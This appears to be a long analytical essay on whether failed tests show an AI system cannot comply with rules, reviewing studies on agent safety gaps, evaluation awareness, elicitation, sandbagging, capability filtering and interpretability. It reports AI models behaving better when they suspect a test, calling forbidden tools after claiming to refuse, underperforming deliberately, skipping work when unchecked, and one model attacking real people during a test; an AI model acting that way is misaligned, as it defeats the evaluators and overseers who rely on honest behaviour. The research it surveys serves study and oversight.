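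Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. These results are a bad sign for weapons that would rely on general-purpose models to interpret images, but they are much weaker evidence about a small network trained only to recognise vehicles.

### When conditions in use differ from the test

The statistical bounds assume that the cases in use come from the same mix as the cases in the test. They often don't, and the difference can be large. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise that tested two models as agents, in several languages, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. The models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of cases on average. The best combinations of model and type of risk reached only 60% to 70%, compared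 with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested models only in conversation.

The two exercises used different models and covered different topics, so the change from talking to acting may explain only part of the drop. The agents also often failed for technical reasons or misused their tools, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. Still, the 99% figure was a poor predictor of how the agents behaved.

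*Mind the GAP* (2026) more closely compares what a model writes with what it does in the same case. It measured how often models that refused a request in writing made the forbidden tool call anyway. The rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude, with instructions that stressed safety, to 79.3% for GPT-5.2, with instructions that encouraged tool use. A few months later, *RAIL Guard* (2026) found a gap of only 0.1%. It suggests that newer models may have improved, and notes that it used clearer scenarios and a strict definition of the gap. Without added safeguards, the agents it tested still made unsafe calls in 10.6% of cases, but they did so without claiming to refuse.

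Harder tests can also expose failures that easier ones miss. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, the model Mistral 7B complied with its rules in the basic scenarios but did substantially worse when the instructions were ambiguous or the tasks complex.

These examples mostly show that good test results can be misleading. A finding of incapacity relies on bad results, which can also mislead, because tests can make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, so a regulator with only the test results would have underestimated all of them.

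### Models that suspect a test

Hsu and Arnesen think the models' guesses about a test's purpose may explain the difference. The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess. In an experiment, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

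Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report accompanying AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

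The 96% measures how often the question came up, not how often the answer changed what the model did. There is less evidence on the second point. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 linked an internal sense of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

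A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result also differs from Hsu and Arnesen's, perhaps because the models and tasks were different.

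Suppose a rule required honest work in 90% of runs. Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 worked honestly in 66% of runs, and a reviewer might have recorded a failure. With the line, it did so in 93%, using the same weights. A model that behaves well only when it expects scrutiny is unreliable, but it is evidently able to behave well. If its owner is allowed to add that line in ordinary use, the 93% result counts against a finding of incapacity.

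A model may also behave badly because it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for judging whether a model is unsafe to deploy, but the behaviour doesn't establish that the model could not have held back.

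Developers can partly overcome these problems by observing models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A government reviewing a new weapon will usually have no record of its use in war. A drone, for example, will not encounter ambulances in a real war until after the review.

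## Whether failure in tests means inability

A model can fail a test and still be able to do the task, because the testers may not have found the prompt, tool or extra training that brings the ability out. The search for these is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in tests and what it could have done with better elicitation. Anyone who concludes that a model is incapable assumes that this gap is too small to change the conclusion, but can tell little about its size from a record of failures.

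In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. They concede that inability is hard to show on this definition, as it is on Harding and Sharadin's.

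A regulator has less reason to object to the dictionary. If the rules let the owner attach one, the model and dictionary together are a permitted configuration that can translate.

Testers can try a series of methods, starting with plain prompts, then worked examples, then tools and repeated attempts, and finally fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. The drone's small vision network takes no prompts, so its reviewer would adjust the threshold and sensors and then go straight to further training. Most elicitation experiments use language models, on which testers can try all of these methods.

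### Prompts and worked examples

A model that fails with a plain prompt may still succeed with a different one. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

A habit can also look like an inability. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) found that models rarely asked what users meant when requests were vague. Four open models asked 0.8% to 2.0% of the time, and three commercial ones 1.6% to 8.8%. Larger models had no consistent advantage, so the paper attributes the low rates to a tendency to answer directly, acquired in later training, rather than to a limit on ability. Prompting made the models ask more often, but the gains soon levelled off, and the researchers turned to further training. A reviewer who had tried only prompts might have mistaken that plateau for the models' limit.

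Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for this and other enhancements. They compared them by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the enhancement. Worked examples had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests and less on others. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests.

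More elaborate prompts can also make a model perform worse. *Caliper* (2026) tested language models on questions about cause and effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% when asked directly and 16.8% with a prompt that made it reason through the causes step by step, largely because 70.1% of its answers to that prompt were invalid. Failure with a more elaborate prompt therefore doesn't rule out success with a simpler one. *Caliper* restricts its conclusion about the models' weaknesses to standard tests without worked examples, and leaves open what fine-tuning or richer elicitation might achieve.

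### Tools and repeated attempts

Davidson and colleagues found similar gains from tools. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, and then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The extra training took about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training. Letting a model write 100 answers and using a second model to pick the best improved results on a mathematics test as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing power to produce.

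Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and do not have high confidence in any single figure, but they think the figures are informative as a group. The gains were also uneven, and one technique brought no improvement on many language tests. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a tool that helps a system with arithmetic will also help it with a task involving ambulances.

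A failed test rules out success only with the tools and effort the testers used, and effort varies a lot. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the evaluator METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software around two of the models it tested and less on the others, and treats its measurements as lower bounds. The same paper cites an audit of 4,766 evaluation papers, in which the median paper's tests lagged the frontier of the time by 10.85 points on a capability index. Many published statements about what AI cannot do are therefore out of date when they appear.

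A model that fails a test even with a large computing budget may still be able to pass it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models write at greater length and resubmit their answers, but calls its results a conservative lower bound because it used one simple set-up. Extra computing power helped little on a medical test, and the paper suggests that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the grader may have stopped registering improvements, or the set-up may have been wrong for the task. Only a lack of knowledge would support a claim of inability.

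### Fine-tuning

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit a dangerous ability. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse requests, or fine-tune a model on the task. The helpful-only version suits tests for dangerous abilities, but in a test of compliance it could lack the safeguards that make the system comply.

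To test how well fine-tuning works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues took models with about 7 billion weights that were good at a task, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. They trained each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

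On tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter teaches a model little. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, including some locked behind different passwords. When good demonstrations were unavailable, training on poor ones and then rewarding correct answers still often recovered most of the ability, as long as the demonstrations were not too poor.

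Fine-tuning also failed in some cases where the model certainly had the ability. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed below the hidden level however many the model saw. On a task that required explaining errors in code, performance stayed far below that level even with good demonstrations, probably because the model could not imitate them well. So if an army retrains its drone on badly labelled photographs and the drone still attacks ambulances, the cause may be the labels. Greenblatt and colleagues add that this kind of fine-tuning does not show what a model could do with tools, or after a training run large enough to teach it something new.

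Models may also underperform deliberately. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct examples as the most widely adopted way to recover the hidden ability. Its experiments use two locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

### The puzzles that were supposed to show a limit

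In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that AI models cannot really reason. The researchers tested "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. They checked every move with a simulator.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too.

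The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to near zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models wrote less working as the puzzles grew, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

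Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in a reply published the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, and Apple included such cases and scored them as failures. Some Tower of Hanoi answers were also too long for the models to write out. A move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the solution for 15 disks takes more than 300,000, but Claude and DeepSeek were limited to 64,000. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print this solution instead. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

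The complaint about River Crossing was right, but the one about length explains fewer of the failures than it seems to. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the limit matters only from about 13 disks, and most models had collapsed before nine. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes output from one to that effect. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the models usually made their first illegal move within about 100 moves, which stopping early to save space does not explain.

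Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results partly supported each side. When given only solvable crossings, the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs in a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had already failed. But in the Tower of Hanoi it still failed at around eight disks, even when it had to write only a few moves at a time. Two copies working together did worse and often got stuck in loops.

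In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. Before this result, a reviewer could have made a reasonable case that language models were incapable of solving the puzzle with ten disks. Several models had failed, the output limit was not to blame, and neither instructions nor smaller steps had helped.

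In their system, each call to the model made a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

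1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose *p* is 99%. Without voting, the chance of making all 1,023 moves for ten disks correctly is about 0.003%. With *k* = 3, which Meyerson and colleagues used, it is about 99.9%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. GPT-4.1-mini's errors were nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. Voting over successive video frames of one ambulance would help a drone much less, because its errors would be more correlated.

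Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their result does not show that the model could have discovered it. But Apple had also supplied a method, which did not help, so the improvement probably came from how the system split up the task and corrected errors. The earlier failures show only that the model failed in the configuration tested.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning. They compared their tests to an exam in which students must do integrals by hand. Excluding tools is fair when studying reasoning, but a legal reviewer has to count any tools that the owner may use.

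A reviewer repeats the mistake made with the impossible crossings if they include photographs in which fog completely hides the vehicle and count every wrong answer against the drone.

### An ability that really seems to be absent

Some models fail a test because they never learned what it requires, and the best evidence for this comes from controlled training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to build models that would lack knowledge of biology useful for weapons even if someone downloaded and retrained them. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which a filter had removed documents containing suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

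The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of questions on related but harmless biology. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version in which they could not compare the options, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. This took 10,000 training steps and about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and in this study some failed even after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles. That fine-tuning did not change the filtered models at all.

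The password-locked models also failed before retraining, but often recovered after one example. The filtered models' resistance to retraining is therefore much better evidence that they lack the knowledge than their initial failure is. O'Brien and colleagues also knew what the filtered models were trained on, and a matching model trained on unfiltered data did learn the material, so the test could evidently detect the knowledge.

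Even so, the filtered models answered the questions well when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt. They lacked the stored knowledge but could use it when it was supplied, so a filtered model with a search engine might pass where the model alone fails. No defence that the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The 305 million tokens are also only about 0.06% of the original training, so the experiment shows that the gap does not close quickly but leaves open whether it would eventually close.

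A weapons reviewer could use a training record in the same way. If the developer shows that the drone's training images included no surrendering soldiers, and training it on a few hundred such images doesn't help, the drone probably lacks the ability to recognise surrender. But the developer could collect many more images, so the record is poor evidence that the inability is inherent.

### Drawing out an ability or creating one

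When fine-tuning succeeds, it may have drawn out an ability that the old weights already contained, or created a new one. A finding that the old model lacked the ability was wrong in the first case but may have been right in the second, though the owner has since replaced that model. An owner who is free to retrain the drone can comply either way, so the distinction matters most when the rules forbid changing the weights or require a new review after changes.

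Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish training that makes reachable behaviour more common (elicitation) from training that brings new behaviour within reach (creation). Behaviour is reachable if the model can practically produce it with a limited budget for sampling, searching and training. Asking whether an answer is possible at all would be useless, because a language model gives nearly every string of words some tiny probability.

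Their argument uses a formula for training that rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original self. For two possible answers, such training changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(Δ*R*/β)

Δ*R* is the difference in reward between the answers, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model complies once in 1,000 tries and Δ*R*/β is 7. Training raises the odds of compliance about 1,100-fold, so the model then complies in 52% of tries. Anyone who had sampled the old model a few thousand times would have seen it comply, even though compliance looks like a new ability after training. If the model had complied once in a billion tries, the same training would have raised the rate only to about one in a million.

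Li and Liu accept that the line depends on the budget. A reviewer who can make 100 tries may classify the same retraining differently from one who can make 10,000. Reviewers who report that a model lacks an ability should therefore state how much sampling and training they tried, as well as the pass rate.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the difference. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training, and propose measuring how much information the model absorbs while it learns. For each training example, they record how surprised the model is by the right answer before it trains on that example, and subtract its average surprise on new examples once training is over. Excess description length is the sum of these differences:

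EDL = Σ (ℓ_*i* − *L*)

where ℓ_*i* is the surprise at example *i* and *L* is the average surprise afterwards, both in bits.

Two imaginary models start out guessing at yes-or-no questions, so each right answer initially carries one bit of surprise. The first answers almost perfectly after seeing one example, so its EDL is about 1 bit. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average surprise of half a bit, so its EDL is about 500 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, and the second had to learn it. Real cases are less clear, partly because a model may learn only the format of the answers from its first few examples.

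Experiments suggest that it often takes very little to bring out a model's latent abilities. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits in a single example could in many cases unlock a large share of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the missing performance. An ability can also survive training that seems to have removed it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found in controlled settings that fine-tuning changed a model's existing abilities only minimally, and that further fine-tuning could restore an ability that seemed lost.

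*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test for hidden behaviour. An earlier search had found unusual prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, but let only 5% of the trainable weights change. The model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced for the false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. When all the trainable weights could change, the model learned all three, and the difference disappeared.

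An auditor might use the same method to ask whether a system already has some tendency to comply, but slow learning doesn't prove that the tendency is absent. Kane and colleagues trained a model to skip part of its work when its instructions suggested that nobody would check. Even that model struggled to learn to skip work more generally when 5% of its weights were free to change. The method measures tendencies in models that are already capable of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

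### What the developer wants the test to show

Researchers have studied elicitation mainly to find dangerous abilities, which developers would rather not discover. Greenblatt and colleagues worry that an AI company might hide its models' abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions.

A developer facing a ban on systems that cannot comply wants its system to pass, so it will try every threshold, sensor and training set that might help. If it has done all this and its drone still attacks ambulances, that failure is probably the best evidence of incapacity that a reviewer can get from tests.

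The developer's successes need more suspicion. The developer may have trained the drone on the same vehicles or stretch of road that the reviewer uses. The Volkswagen case fits this situation better than the one Greenblatt and colleagues cite it for. Volkswagen's software ran the full emissions controls during official tests and cut them back on the road, so the cars could meet the limit but did not meet it in use. A reviewer can guard against this by keeping some test cases secret and insisting that the army receive the same weights and settings that passed.

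A developer may also want its system to fail. Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop its chatbot from giving a certain kind of advice, and the company replies that this is technically infeasible. The company can produce supporting evidence without lying by testing a plain prompt, adding a few weak demonstrations, and reporting that nothing worked. The regulator should ask which methods the company tried, with what data, and for how many engineer-weeks.

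A claim that enhancing a model would cost too much also needs figures. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a company that could afford to train the model can usually afford to try enhancing it. Objections to running costs are stronger, since some methods multiplied those costs by 100 or more.

A regulator could test the company's testers by giving them a password-locked model without the password and asking them to bring out its hidden ability. If they can't recover an ability that is known to be there, their failure to bring out compliant behaviour in the company's own model is weak evidence that the model is incapable of it. Success would show that their methods work on at least one kind of hidden ability, though an ability hidden in a real system may be harder to bring out.

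Outside critics have an incentive to find failures, but they can usually test a system only by prompting it. Kane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model without seeing its weights, could be adapted for audits. Without such access, critics can't run the strongest tests, and the developer can answer every failure they report by saying they didn't try hard enough to make the system comply.

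## Looking inside the model for a missing ability

Reviewers who test or retrain a model judge it by its outputs. Someone who has the weights can also look at what happens inside the network. For every input, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The drone's reviewer could record the activations for a picture of an ambulance and compare them with those for a truck. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from such recordings and from the weights, how networks reach their outputs. Its tools are much better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent.

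### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To build one for the drone, the reviewer would run a few thousand labelled pictures through the network and record the activations at one layer. If *h* is the list of activations for one picture, a linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and classifies the vehicle as an ambulance if the score is above zero. Training sets *w* and *b* and leaves the drone's network alone. The reviewer gets an accuracy figure on new pictures, and a direction, *w*, along which the activations for ambulances and trucks differ.

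In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They used 4,046 examples from the model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were embedded in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on test data with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

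A good probe score shows that the activations carry the information in a simple form, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that those activations may have no causal effect on the output. This is a serious problem for scientists who want to explain the network, but a smaller one for a regulator. If a probe can tell ambulances from trucks well enough, the owner can attach it to the drone and block fire whenever it detects an ambulance, which refutes the incapacity claim if the rules permit the addition.

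A probe can also fail when the network does contain the information. Suppose the network records the type of vehicle in two activations, each either +1 or −1, and the vehicle is an ambulance when the signs match. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A more complex probe could classify all four, but a sufficiently powerful one might learn to recognise ambulances itself. Its success would then show that the camera captures enough to identify an ambulance, but not that the network has learned to do so.

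The reviewer also has to know what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. Researchers understood only in retrospect that it was using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. Someone who had looked for carried digits, as in human addition, might have found none and concluded that the network could not add.

### Sparse autoencoders

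Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels, so they don't have to guess the concepts in advance. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which is why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts the activations *h* into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimises

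‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ*S*

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt version, *S* measures how much of the long list is active, and λ sets the penalty for that activity. Each entry in the list is a feature. A person or another AI model names the feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The result resembles a parts list, and a complete one would be very useful for proving incapacity. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this hope as "enumerative safety". If researchers could identify every component of a model and none related to bioweapons, the model probably could not explain how to make a bioweapon. Similarly, if a complete list of the drone's components included none that responds to surrender, that would be good evidence that the drone cannot recognise surrender.

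Current lists of features are far from complete. To measure how much an autoencoder leaves out, researchers put its rebuilt activations back into the model. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when this was done to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real networks, but nobody can check this directly because nobody knows a real network's true features.

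A feature may also be missing from the list because of the data used to train the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats had one. A reviewer who used only the first kind might have concluded that the model had no concept of refusal.

Smith and colleagues tested autoencoders on the same task as their probes. No single feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half of the gap to the linear probes. Linear probes also did worse on the activations the autoencoder rebuilt than on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

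The linear probes had already shown that Gemma's activations contained the information needed to detect harmful intent, so a reviewer who relied on single autoencoder features would have wrongly reported it as missing. Smith and colleagues later gave this research lower priority, though they still found autoencoders useful for spotting faults in their data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) spotted similar faults with simpler methods.

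### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an answer. For one prompt and one output word, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one promoted or suppressed others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, in which researchers train a replacement model that uses features in place of the original model's neurons, then trace the steps in the replacement.

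*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement model with 30 million features. One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

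The experiment is good evidence that the model took an intermediate step through Texas. But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for a smaller, 18-layer model. The largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded cases where the original predicted the next word very confidently.

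To make the replacement match on a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which stand for what the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information the model moves from one word to another. The graph can therefore show that information moved but not why. Finally, they prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. An ability could be in any part the graph leaves out.

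The Anthropic team's work on rhyming poems shows how ambiguous a negative result can be. In about half of the poems they investigated, the researchers found features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", already active before Haiku began the second line of a couplet. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the replacement model lacked the right features. Lindsey and colleagues write that a safety audit's failure to find problems would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. A failure to find an ability is similarly weak evidence that the model lacks it.

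Positive findings can be more useful, sometimes because they show that a system failed at something it is able to do. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Changing these features could make the model act as if it did not know something it knew. If a reviewer traced a drone's failures to features like these, the reviewer would have reason to adjust them before declaring the drone incapable.

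### Switching parts off

The Texas experiment is close to ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a network and watch what changes. They can set that part's activations to zero, or replace them with an average or with values from another input. If the drone stops recognising ambulances when the reviewer switches off a particular group of neurons, it was using those neurons. Unlike a probe, ablation can therefore show that a network uses information.

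If nothing changes, however, the part may still have been producing the behaviour, with another part taking over when it was disabled. Sharkey and colleagues list this "backup" behaviour among the problems that methods for finding circuits handle poorly. In the Dallas example, the Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas, so blocking one route might not have removed the answer. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task closely but its behaviour on individual examples poorly. A reviewer who found a "vehicle recognition circuit" therefore could not assume that it explains how the model handles every ambulance.

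The most important evidence against an incapacity claim is an improvement in performance after part of the model is switched off. Sharkey and colleagues describe research that found a single direction in the activations of chat models that is causally important for refusing harmful requests. Intervening on it can easily undo the training that makes models refuse, so the models already had the ability to answer. Likewise, if suppressing a few neurons made the drone spare ambulances, that would refute the claim that its weights contain no ability to do so.

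Failing to find an intervention that helps proves much less than finding one, because there are too many to test. A group of only 100 neurons has about 10^30 combinations that someone could switch off.

### When someone understands the whole network

The best case for inspection comes from very small networks, which researchers can understand well enough to prove a mathematical guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) studied single-layer networks that read a list of numbers and output the largest.

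Suppose the list contains four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all 64^4 possible lists, nearly 17 million, would prove how accurate it is. An explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof. If the network gives most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output, the proof can check the attention for two numbers at a time. There are 2,016 pairs, and the attention also depends on which of the 64 numbers comes last in the list, so this takes about 129,000 comparisons, plus a check that the copying works.

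*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. A verifier program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach. More faithful explanations give higher guarantees and shorter proofs. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, so a regulator would not have to trust the person who wrote the explanation.

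This kind of guarantee resolves the doubt left by the other methods, because the proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. But it guarantees a *minimum* accuracy, which is what a developer needs to prove compliance, while an objector needs a maximum to prove that the system can't comply. Someone could probably adapt the method to prove that a particular network must fail on most inputs of some kind, but the proof would cover only that network's current weights, and a few hundred ordinary tests would reveal nearly as much about them.

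The method also becomes much harder to use on larger networks. Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. An explanation never accounts for every number in the network, and a proof has to cover the case where all the unexplained terms push towards the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically shift the result by about 0.1, and the network is almost always right. In the worst case they shift it by 1, so the proof fails. Larger networks have more unexplained terms, and errors in one layer feed into the next. Sharkey and colleagues consider verification of large, general systems well beyond what the field can do, and note that even the proofs for a one-layer network were very difficult to produce.

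Two papers from 2026 instead describe training networks to be easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), training forced most of the weights in small language models to zero. The great majority of the weights could then be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models, but that majority includes the zeros, which need no explanation. According to the paper, knowing when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does, and whether the result would hold in larger models remains open.

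*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found interpretable circuits in a five-layer model trained on simple stories. The features concerned grammar, characters' states and basic narrative conventions. Abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world were beyond a model of that size.

These results matter more for the drone than for a chatbot, because a government could order a small vision network trained to be readable. But both papers studied text, so someone would first have to show that the approach works for pictures of vehicles without making the network worse at recognising them.

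### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without access to the weights. The drone's vision network produces no such text, but an AI agent that handles medical records might. Suppose the agent keeps disclosing records unlawfully and never mentions the patient's consent in its reasoning. This would not be enough to show that the agent cannot apply the consent rule.

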